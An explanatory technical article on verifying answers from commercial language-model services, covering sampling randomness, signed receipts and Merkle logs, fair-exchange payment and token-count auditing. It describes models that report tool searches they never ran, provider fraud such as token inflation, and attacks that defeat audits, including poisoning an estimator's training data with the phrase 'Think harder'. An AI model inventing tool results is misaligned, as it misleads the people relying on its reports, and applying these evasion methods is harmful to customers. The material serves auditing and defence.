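# Verifying nondeterministic language-model outputs: what can be proven about an inference result and what cannot

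## What can be claimed about a model's answer, and where the randomness comes from

Verifying language-model inference means checking claims about which model produced an answer, under which settings and at what price, and whether the content is right. A language model is a program that takes a text and scores every possible next piece of it, and inference means running that program to produce an answer. Few organisations have the hardware and skills to run large models, so most users send their requests to a company, the provider, that runs the model and charges by the amount of text. The verifier is the customer, auditor or other machine that checks the provider's claims.

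Most software can be checked by running it again on the same input and comparing the outputs. A language-model service chooses its words partly by chance, so two honest runs can return different texts, and a mismatch by itself proves nothing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving individual answers from commercial services, lists shortcuts the provider may have taken: a smaller model at busy times, weights (the model's learned numbers) in a coarser format, a shortened input, a cheaper hidden prompt, less reasoning before the answer, or a stored reply to a similar earlier request. Each saves the provider money, and customers, who see only the text, cannot detect it from that text if it happens only occasionally. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a method for identifying models from their output, cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama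 models produced output statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Such a result shows a deviation but does not establish whether the provider intended it.

A customer pays a service to summarise a 40-page lease. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the wording, is set to 0.8. The summary reads well but omits a clause that charges tenants a penalty for leaving early. The customer wants to know whether the service cheated, an unlucky random draw caused the omission, or the model is poor at this task.

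### How a model draws a token

Models read and write in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models, so a 40-page lease with 3,000 characters to the page comes to roughly 34,000 tokens. The model writes its answer one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $\ell_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature,

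$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Lowering $T$ widens the gaps between logits and makes the top-scoring token more likely, while raising it narrows them. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so services handle that setting by always choosing the token with the highest logit, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls greedy sampling. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a temperature range of 0 to 2 and uses 0.8 as an example of a value that makes output more random.

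Suppose the lease summary has just finished a sentence about the deposit, and only three tokens can begin the next one: "Rent", "Early" (for the early termination clause, which contains the penalty) and "Pets".

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0 | at T = 0.7 | at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2.0 | 1 | 0.771 | 0.665 |
| Early | 1.0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.245 |
| Pets | 0.0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.090 |

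To draw a token, the service can lay these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and see where a pseudo-random number falls. Suppose the number is 0.72. At temperature 1, "Rent" covers the range up to 0.665 and "Early" covers the range from there to 0.910, so the summary goes on to early termination. At 0.7, "Rent" reaches 0.771, so the same number picks "Rent". It also picks "Rent" at the customer's setting of 0.8, where the boundary is 0.731. At temperature 0, the service doesn't use the number and picks "Rent" on every run. The summary might still mention the penalty a few sentences later, but an omission can depend on a choice like this one. Temperature 0 would not have protected the customer either, because it only makes the choice repeatable, and the repeated choice may be the one that skips the clause.

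With top-p, the service keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest before the draw. With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, "Pets" is dropped, the probability of "Rent" rises to 0.731, and the random number 0.72 now gives "Rent". Top-k, a related setting, keeps a fixed number of tokens. Most current engines get the same probabilities with a different method, described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). These engines add a random amount, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and choose the token with the highest total.

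A formula generates the pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. In an example from Cohere's documentation, the request "say a random word" with the seed 45 returns "onomatopoeia" twice in a row. Model providers do not guarantee identical outputs, however. Cohere warns that updates to the model may invalidate a seed. OpenAI, in its guide to the feature, describes outputs with matching seeds and settings as mostly identical, and its reference page now marks the seed parameter as deprecated.

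The specification is the process that the customer and provider have agreed on. It consists of the weights, number format, prompt template, sampling settings and, if the parties fix one, the seed. Without a specification there is nothing to verify against, and a customer can be mistaken about what it contains. For example, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts temperature, top-p or top-k. A request that sets them still succeeds, but the values have no effect. If the customer had sent the lease to that model, the specification would not have included the temperature of 0.8.

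### Sampling randomness and numerical noise

The number 0.72 is an instance of sampling randomness, which the service introduces on purpose when it draws tokens at nonzero temperature. A verifier who knows the seed and the drawing procedure can reproduce it exactly. Numerical noise consists of small, unintended differences in the logits that come from rounding and the order of arithmetic. Thinking Machines points out that this noise causes services to return different texts for the same request even at temperature 0. *LLM-42* (2026), a system for making served output repeatable, also treats variation from the sampling settings as intentional and aims to remove only the variation that remains once those settings are fixed.

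Numerical noise can change which token a random draw selects. Suppose one run computes a logit of 1.99 instead of 2.00 for "Rent". At temperature 1, the boundary between "Rent" and "Early" moves from 0.6652 to 0.6630, so the same seed gives a different token if the draw falls between those values, which happens about once in 450 draws. At temperature 0, the shift changes nothing here because "Rent" still leads by a wide margin; noise matters there only when the two highest logits nearly tie. But an answer contains hundreds of draws, and after one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text, so two summaries can diverge permanently. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore measures the noise as a shift in token probabilities, not as a count of changed texts, and notes that it may also affect performance at temperatures above zero.

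When the provider and verifier share a seed, sampling randomness no longer makes their runs differ, but numerical noise still can. A verifier who compares runs therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest provider can deviate within that tolerance without being detected by the comparison.

### Hash, signature and commitment

Almost every scheme for checking a provider uses three tools from cryptography, including hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different-looking value, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same value. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

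A commitment is a short published value that binds its author to data without revealing the data. A common way to make one is to hash the data together with a random number and publish the result. The author can later reveal the data and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. A provider that commits to a seed before it receives the lease cannot later switch to a seed that suits it better. None of these tools shows whether a text is true, because a provider can sign or commit to a false summary too.

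### Five claims about an answer

What a verifier may want to establish runs from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The customer and the provider exchanged this text, in this order, at this price. The customer sent all 40 pages, the provider returned this summary, and the bill matches the agreed rate for the tokens used.
2. The specified model computed the answer. The provider ran the agreed weights, in the agreed number format, over the whole lease.
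3. The provider drew the tokens by the agreed rule, here temperature 0.8 with whatever top-p and seed the parties fixed.
4. The content is correct. What the summary states about the lease is true, and the summary does what the request asked.
5. The content is good. A tenant who reads it learns what matters, in sensible proportion.

Claims about the exchange, the computation and the draw concern the process, while claims about correctness and quality concern the content. The claims are ordered by how much the customer would gain from each, but a higher claim does not always include the lower ones. Price is the clearest example, because the bill can be wrong even when the right model writes the right answer. Some providers bill for reasoning tokens that they never show to the customer, and *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing such services, notes that a false token count leaves no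 observable signal in the output.

Proof that a provider ran the specified model does not establish that the answer was correctly sampled from it. Some checks compare a compact record of the model's internal state with the verifier's own computation over the same text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a malicious provider could take arbitrary text, run the specified model over it and pass with a perfect score. A cheaper model could therefore have written the lease summary before the specified model processed it. Sampling can also go wrong by accident. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug that Anthropic disclosed in its own service, which for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English requests, and code contained obvious syntax errors. A check of the weights alone would have missed the bug because the fault was in the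 sampling.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, give a formal version of what a customer pays for. Service integrity holds on a set of requests if, for every request $x$ in it,

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$$

Here $M^*$ is the model in the contract and $S$ is whatever actually serves the request. $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are the probability distributions over the answers each would give, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The other equation requires the charge $c$ to equal what the published pricing function $\pi$ yields for the usage $\tau$. Neither equation requires the answer to be true, and the survey excludes factual errors that involve no adversary. The definition also compares distributions, so a single summary cannot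 satisfy or violate it. Unless the parties fix a seed, "drawn by the agreed rule" describes probabilities, and a very wide range of texts is possible under it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that customers cannot adopt any of the surveyed cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation.

The line between correctness and quality is less sharp, and the missing penalty clause is a borderline case. Every sentence in the summary may be true. If the customer had asked for a list of all payments a tenant could owe, leaving out the penalty would clearly be an error. But the customer asked for a summary, and two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a summary of a lease must mention the penalty.

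### An honest process can give a wrong answer, and a dishonest one a right answer

A verifier can confirm how a model produced an answer even when the answer is wrong, and legal questions provide a clear example. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 disputes from US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They asked three models which party should win, twenty times per question, at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 named each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are long out of date and their rates are no guide to current ones, but the point about verification doesn't depend on the rates. If the providers served exactly the models they named, a verifier could have confirmed the process, within numerical tolerance, for two runs that named opposite winners, even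 though only one could match the court's decision.

A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. The models agreed with the courts between 46% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Removing the randomness would not have improved that agreement, since a perfectly repeatable model can give the same wrong answer every time.

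The reverse can also happen. Suppose the provider gives the lease to a model a tenth of the size, and the small model happens to catch every clause. Or suppose the lease is a standard form and the provider returns a summary it made last week for another tenant. In both cases the customer gets a correct summary, but the provider has broken the agreement.

The same separation applies to the customer's three explanations. Cheating means the provider did not follow the agreed process, whereas an unlucky draw or a poor model can cause the omission even if the provider did. Which of those two it was depends on how often the specified model, at temperature 0.8, leaves the penalty out of a summary of this lease. If that happens in 5% of runs, the customer was unlucky, but if it happens in 60%, the model is poor at the task and auditing the provider will not improve the next summary. Proof of cheating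 would not always show why the penalty was left out. If the provider cut the input at page 30 and the clause is on page 34, the cut explains the omission. But if the provider used coarser weights, the model might have omitted the clause with the agreed weights too.

A single summary is weak evidence for any of this. Suppose the specified model omits the clause 5% of the time, a cheaper substitute omits it 40% of the time, and the provider sends one request in twenty to the substitute. The substitute is eight times as likely to omit the clause, but a summary without the clause has only about a 30% chance of having come from the substitute, because the specified model handles far more requests. The customer could send the lease ten more times to learn roughly how often the service omits the clause now. But showing what the provider ran for the original summary requires evidence from the time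 of that request.

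## Records of what was asked, answered and in what order

The customer may not notice the missing clause until months later, when they move out early and are charged the penalty. By then the provider could have edited its log, and the customer could have edited the summary. A tamper-evident record lets each side detect the other's changes, though it doesn't prevent them. Its basic unit is the receipt, a signed record of one request, answer or tool call.

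### A receipt for one exchange

The provider makes a receipt by hashing the request together with its settings, hashing the answer, and signing both hashes. The customer can check the receipt against their own copies of both texts, so neither side can later change a word unnoticed.

Both sides have to hash exactly the same bytes, and software along the way may reorder the fields of a request or rewrite 1.0 as 1. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes an add-on for existing model services that first puts every request and answer into one standard form. Most services also send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and Guan's design links the pieces. In simplified notation, with $H$ for the hash function, $m_i$ for the $i$-th piece and $N$ for a nonce (a random number that the customer picks for this request alone),

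$$r = H(\text{request}, \text{settings}, N), \qquad c_0 = H(r), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1},\, H(i, m_i))$$

The provider signs $r$ and the last value, $c_n$, and attaches the signature to the final piece. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so dropping, inserting or swapping a piece changes $c_n$. If the connection breaks halfway, the final signature never arrives and the customer knows that the text is incomplete. That could matter for the lease, since a missing last paragraph might have contained the penalty.

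Companies between the customer and the provider sometimes have legitimate reasons to add fields to a request, such as a tracking number. Guan therefore lets the customer choose which fields the hash covers. In one mode the hash also records which of the chosen fields were absent, so the check fails if, for example, a company in between adds a limit on the answer's length when the customer set none. The customer can also mark the receipt as required, so that a service that can't produce one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

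### Linking the entries

A single receipt doesn't show what came before or after it. In a hash chain, every entry in a log contains the hash of the entry before it. If the provider edits entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 3, so the provider has to rewrite entry 3, then entry 4, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who kept the hash of a later entry can detect the rewriting.

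Hash chains are slow to check because a verifier who holds only the latest hash may have to work through almost all of a million-entry log to confirm that it contains an old entry. A Merkle tree, in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it, cuts the work to a few steps. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree for logs because existing cryptographic methods were too slow. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, use almost the same structure in their specification for transparency logs, which are public, append-only lists. The logs they specify hold website certificates, but the method works for any data.

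Suppose the provider's log has four entries, and the lease summary is the third:

```
            R4
          /    \
       h12      h34
      /   \    /   \
    h1    h2  h3    h4
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the entries. The row above holds $h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4)$, and the root is $R_4 = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$. The specification puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of inner nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as an entry. The provider signs the root and publishes it.

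To prove that the lease summary is in the log, the provider sends the customer an inclusion proof, which here consists of $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The customer then:

1. hashes their own copy of the entry to get $h_3$;
2. combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$;
3. combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$ and compares the result with the published root.

Proving to a customer that a log of a million entries contains their entry takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The customer never sees the other entries.

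The root changes whenever the log grows, so the customer also needs to know that the new log still contains the old one. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had three entries, $R_3 = H(h_{12}, h_3)$. The consistency proof between $R_3$ and $R_4$ consists of $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The customer rebuilds the old root from $h_{12}$ and $h_3$, then uses all three hashes to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the provider had since altered entry 2, $h_{12}$ would be different, and no set of hashes would reproduce both roots.

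All this works only if somebody has kept the old root. Otherwise, an operator could alter a record and recompute the whole tree without anyone being able to tell, as transparency.dev's guide to log software, *Verifiable data structures*, points out.

### Order and time

Sequence numbers and positions in the chain show the order in which the provider recorded events, which isn't always the order they happened in. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software. When several calls run at once, the recorder writes them one after another but can tag them as simultaneous, so that an investigator doesn't mistake the order of writing for cause and effect.

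A date that the provider writes into its own receipt is weak evidence in a dispute with that provider. The nonce is better evidence of the earliest possible time, because the provider could not have signed it before the customer sent it. A root published outside the provider's control sets the latest possible time, since every entry under that root must already have existed. If the customer sent the nonce at 10:02 and an outside log recorded the root at 10:05, the provider made the receipt within those three minutes. The text itself may be older, since a provider can put a stored summary in a fresh receipt with the new nonce and still pass every check.

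The outside party can be a timestamping company, a transparency log or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only the blockchain lets the two sides avoid agreeing in advance on whom to trust, but concede that the other options may be cheaper and simpler where such an agreement exists. The case for a blockchain looks weak for a customer and a provider, who already have a contract and could name a timestamping company in it, but stronger for two organisations whose agents met by chance and who later have a dispute.

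### What the layers detect, and what they cost

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines all of these parts. It chains the events, gathers every 100 of them into a Merkle tree, hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's value, and publishes the result on a blockchain. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and added the layers one at a time:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
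|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain detected changes at nine positions out of ten. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. These rates follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed.

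Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The researchers estimated that publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices. The batch size also determines how much an intruder can rewrite, because events since the last published root have no outside protection. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events exposed. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper blockchain to $22.95.

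### Omissions, double logs and false entries

A provider can leave an exchange out of its log, and every hash in the log will still verify. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the paper also proves that a provider's own log cannot rule out a violation. A provider that did nothing wrong and one that left its violation out can produce the same valid log, so an auditor cannot tell from the log which is which. A single authentic entry can prove a violation, but proving that none occurred requires independent records that would have shown it.

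Customers are better placed than auditors to detect missing records, at least of their own requests. In the system Laurie and colleagues specify, a log that accepts an entry returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. Anyone with such a promise can demand an inclusion proof, and failure to produce one is evidence against the log. A customer with a receipt for the lease summary could do the same. An auditor who wants to know how many tenants received summaries without the penalty has no receipts with which to demand proofs.

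The provider can also keep two logs, showing the customer one that contains the exchange and a regulator one that doesn't. Each log passes its own inclusion and consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues accept that this loophole means users have to trust the log. Users could detect the second log by comparing the roots they have received, which the specification calls gossip but does not define. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove the deception, since an honest log has only one root for each number of entries. Publishing each root where everyone reads it would also let users detect the second log.

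Finally, the provider can sign a false statement, such as a receipt that names the large model when a small one ran, or a bill with the wrong token count. Guan states that the proposed receipts do not prove which weights ran, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that the answer is true.

### Who signs

A provider's own receipt is weak evidence because it comes from the party being checked, but it does commit the provider to one account. If the receipt lists the agreed model and other evidence later contradicts it, the customer has a signed false statement, which is more useful in court than a vague memory of a product page.

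The same receipt is much stronger evidence against a reseller. Guan cites an audit in which Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. These services appeared in 187 research papers, and almost 46% of the endpoints tested failed an identity check. If the original model company signed its answers, a reseller could not pass off another model's text as that company's.

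An agent's operator normally writes the log of what the agent did, and can rewrite it to hide something. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) presents a protocol, Sello, in which each outside service that the agent calls signs a receipt instead. Neither the agent nor its operator holds a signing key. The agent carries an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. After handling a call, the service records hashes of the input and output, along with the result and the time. It encrypts this record so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a transparency log. The owner later finds the receipts by searching the log for the token's hash.

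A receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the call. On an Apple laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one. These times exclude network delay because the tests used a simulated log on the same machine. The protocol also limits the use of stolen keys. A thief who steals a service's key in June can write a receipt dated May, but the log records its own arrival time for each receipt, and owners reject any that arrived after the key was cancelled. Forgeries that reach the log between the theft and the cancellation still pass.

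Figuera acknowledges several gaps. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. A service can conspire with the operator, and the log can return only ten valid receipts when twenty match. Owners who need the full set could download the entire log or have services submit to several logs. Services also have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

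In the lease example, receiver signing adds nothing if the customer deals directly with the provider, because the provider is the service that receives the call. It would help if the customer had used a legal-advice app that passed the lease on to a model company, because the model company's receipt would show what the app sent.

Another kind of receipt guards against the model itself, which sometimes reports the results of searches it never ran. The lease assistant might claim to have found no complaints about the landlord in a public register that it never checked. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the runtime, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, signs a receipt for each call with a key the model never sees. A checker then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If a claimed search has no receipt, the model invented it, and if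 the receipt records three results, "no complaints found" is false.

Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91% of errors overall, wrongly flagged 4% of clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The 91% figure is doubtful because the six types of error are equally common in the test and their separate detection rates average about 87%. Basu also describes detecting invented calls as deterministic, yet the system missed nearly 6% of them. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones, since a paraphrase can mislead even when every count and name in it is right.

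These receipts use a keyed hash, where the same secret key creates and checks the signature. Anyone who can verify a receipt could therefore have forged it. This is enough for a provider to catch its own model's fabrications, but it doesn't protect a customer against the provider.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to let the organisations using it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

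The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

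Article 12 does not require hashes, signatures or an outside copy, so a provider could comply with an ordinary log that it can edit. But *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors fall short of the article where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. A tool that summarises leases for tenants is probably not high-risk, in which case any logging duty would have to come from the customer's contract.

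### The lease summary, months later

Suppose the customer did get a complete record, with a nonce, a signed receipt, an inclusion proof and a root published elsewhere. When the demand for the penalty arrives, the record proves that the provider accepted a request containing all 40 pages and returned exactly this text between 10:02 and 10:05. If the provider now produces a better summary and insists it sent that one, or the customer deletes a sentence about the penalty and blames the provider, the altered text won't match the record.

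The record doesn't prove that the model processed page 34, since the provider could have hashed the whole lease and then given the model only part of it. Rerunning the request may not help either. Diagrid, which sells such records, acknowledges in *How does Catalyst achieve verifiability for steps that involve non-deterministic model responses?* that they prove provenance and not repeatability. The receipt would also have passed verification if the summary had left out the rent.

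## Payment, delivery and token counts

A signed record shows what the two sides exchanged, but the customer still has to pay, and the bill may be wrong. A person who buys one lease summary can pay by card and complain later, but an agent that buys thousands of small services needs a program that releases each payment as soon as a condition is met. The program can check whether a deadline has passed, a signature is valid, a revealed value matches a hash that the parties fixed earlier, or a cryptographic proof passes verification.

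Each check gives a yes-or-no answer that anyone can recompute from the same data. Smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain, depend on this because many computers run the same contract and must all reach the same result.

### Who moves first

If the customer pays first, the provider can keep the money and send nothing. If the provider sends the summary first, the customer can read it and refuse to pay, and the provider can't take it back. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for a protocol that prevents this. If both sides follow the rules and both items match their descriptions, each side must get the other's item. A side that follows the rules must eventually learn whether the exchange succeeded. If one side cheats, the honest side must lose nothing of value.

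The two sides cannot simply send their items at the same moment, because a transfer takes time and either side can stop partway. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without a participant everyone trusts, even if the network delivers messages on time.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol that needs this third party only when one side cheats or crashes. For example, the provider could first send the summary encrypted so that only the third party can read it. If the customer pays and the provider then stops responding, the third party decrypts the summary. If it finds only garbage, it can at least establish who cheated. Pagnia and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of fairness, in which an honest party can only prove to a court that it followed the rules. Signed receipts support this kind, but relying on them requires a lawsuit.

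### Escrow and machine payments

In escrow, the third party holds the money until a condition holds. A smart contract can play this part, as in the zero-knowledge contingent payments that *FairSwap* (2018) takes as its starting point:

1. The provider encrypts the item with a key $k$ and sends the customer the encrypted item and the hash $H(k)$. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted item is the promised one without revealing it.
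2. The customer puts the price into a contract that pays the provider for a key matching the hash.
3. The provider publishes $k$. The contract hashes it, compares the result with $H(k)$ and pays, and the customer decrypts the item.

If the provider doesn't publish the key by the contract's deadline, the customer gets the money back. The proof takes a lot of computation for large items, so *FairSwap* uses the contract as a judge only if the two sides disagree.

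The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, works without escrow. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of about 130 million transactions by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since late 2025. In an example from *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), an agent asks a weather service for data. The server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price of 0.01 USDC, about one US cent. The agent resends the request with a signed payment authorisation. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and the agent's balance, and later settles the payment on a blockchain.

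The server's operator decides whether to deliver before or after settlement, and therefore who bears the risk. Ling and colleagues tested a model service that delivered first. They sent 50 requests at once with a spending limit of one cent. The service checked separately that there was enough money for each request, delivered text worth 4.7 cents and collected 0.1 cents. If a service settles first, the customer may pay and receive nothing. The payment signature covers the payee, the amount and the expiry date, but not the request. In all 100 trials, a payment signed for one item unlocked a different item at the same price. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a study of deployed facilitators, also found widespread violations of its security rules.

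### Why a contract cannot pay for a good summary

All fair-exchange protocols need a way to test whether the item delivered is the one promised. Pagnia and colleagues assume a function that takes an item and a description and returns true only if they match. For a known file, the function can compare hashes. A summary that the model has not yet written has no hash, so the customer and provider would need other conditions, such as "at most 500 words" and "contains the word penalty". A summary with the sentence "The lease contains no penalty" would meet both conditions even if the lease did contain one.

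"The summary is good" can't be a condition of this kind, because there is no agreed way to compute it from the text. The parties can instead have the contract pay once a named person signs a statement that the summary is good. A customer who held the signing key could read the summary and refuse to sign, and a provider who held it would always sign, so the key has to go to someone else. The contract then checks only that this judge signed. A language model could be the judge, but both sides would have to trust its verdict, which may change from run to run. A dispute procedure has to settle whether the customer must pay for poor work.

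### One text, several token counts

Even when both sides agree that the customer owes money, they can disagree about how much. Most model services charge per token, and nobody knows the number of tokens until the model has finished. In x402's "upto" scheme, the customer signs an authorization for a maximum charge, and the provider later counts the tokens and deducts the cost of the answer.

Tokens vary in length, so the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, while the customer sees the same word. Competition can make this worse, because a provider that advertises a 20% lower price per token and reports 25% more tokens earns as much per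 answer as an honest rival and attracts more customers.

Publishing the model's token probabilities would expose crude splits, because the model would almost never produce them. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcount without finding the longest one. A simple method that splits some tokens and checks whether the result looks plausible raised the count for a small Llama model by up to 11.2% with top-p at 0.99, and by 0.28% with top-p at 0.90. Both tests used a temperature of 1.3, higher than most users would choose.

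The same paper works out which prices remove the incentive. Suppose the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. If two splits of the same text had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the dearer one, so all splits must cost the same. One possible split is into single characters. "Dam" must therefore cost as much as "D", "a" and "m" together, and the price of any answer $t$ is

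$$r(t) = \sum_{\sigma} \mathrm{count}_\sigma(t)\, r(\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all characters and $\mathrm{count}_\sigma(t)$ is the number of times $\sigma$ appears. No other additive price removes the incentive. If every character costs the same, the bill is simply the number of characters times a fixed rate.

Suppose the model wrote the 3,500-character lease summary in 1,000 tokens, at a price of $10 per million tokens. If 3.5 characters per token is typical, the equivalent price is $2.86 per million characters.

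| Provider's report | Bill per token | Bill per character |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens (honest) | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |
| 1,200 tokens (200 tokens split in two) | 1.2 cents | 1.0 cent |

The drawback is that the provider's costs still depend on the number of tokens. If generating a million tokens costs the provider $6, the summary costs 0.6 cents and leaves a margin of 40%. A summary with the same number of characters in a language that averages two characters per token would take 1,750 tokens and cost 1.05 cents, slightly more than the provider earns. In the paper's experiments with the small Llama model and the same 40% margin, 93.3% of answers stayed profitable, and the losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English. Providers might respond by charging more for those languages. Pricing by character also doesn't stop them from making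 the model wordier.

### Hidden reasoning

Per-character pricing works because the customer can count the characters. Some models write a long working text before the answer, and many providers show at most a summary of it, so customers cannot count the tokens in this hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage report from OpenAI's o4-mini with 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden and the customer could check only the other 326. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 25 to 46 hidden tokens for each visible one across four OpenAI models. Providers have legitimate reasons for hiding the text, because competitors could use it to copy the model's methods and attackers could use it to get around safety rules.

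Charging only for the visible answer would make the bill checkable but move the risk to the provider. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the provider anything from 1 to 9 cents, depending on how long the model reasoned. At a price of 1 cent, customers whose prompts provoke long reasoning can get nine times what they pay for, while at 9 cents, customers with easy questions can pay nine times the cost. The best compromise is 3 cents, at which customers pay up to three times the cost and the provider may recover only a third of it. Ling and colleagues prove more generally that if the model can write up to $\Theta$ hidden tokens per visible token, any price based on the visible text alone is wrong by a factor of at least $\sqrt{1+\Theta}$ for either the provider or the customer.

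### Auditing the count

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked three published methods for auditing token counts and defeated all of them. CoIn, the weakest of the three, requires the provider to split its hidden reasoning into 256-token blocks and commit to them in a Merkle tree. The auditor then samples some blocks and scores them for coherence and relevance to the answer. The commitment stops the provider from changing the blocks later but doesn't show that the model wrote them while answering. By appending copies of the whole reasoning text, Hoque and colleagues inflated the count by 1,469% on average without detection, which would turn a correct bill of $100 into about $1,569. An auditor can reject identical blocks because their hashes match, but adding a few tokens to each copy avoids this check and still inflated the count by 687%. A better defence is to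 choose the scoring model only after the provider has committed, which cut the share of invented blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%.

PALACE, a method by Wang and colleagues, estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its estimate fell within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions, but only for 58% to 64% of questions in coding, medicine and mathematics. Errors partly cancel over many requests, and the total was off by 5% to 17%. The method could therefore catch a provider that doubles every count, but not one that adds 10%. It also learns from data that the provider supplies and could tamper with. Hoque and colleagues added the phrase "Think harder" to about 5% of the training answers and inflated the counts for those answers. Afterwards, including the phrase in an answer raised the estimate by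 247% on average.

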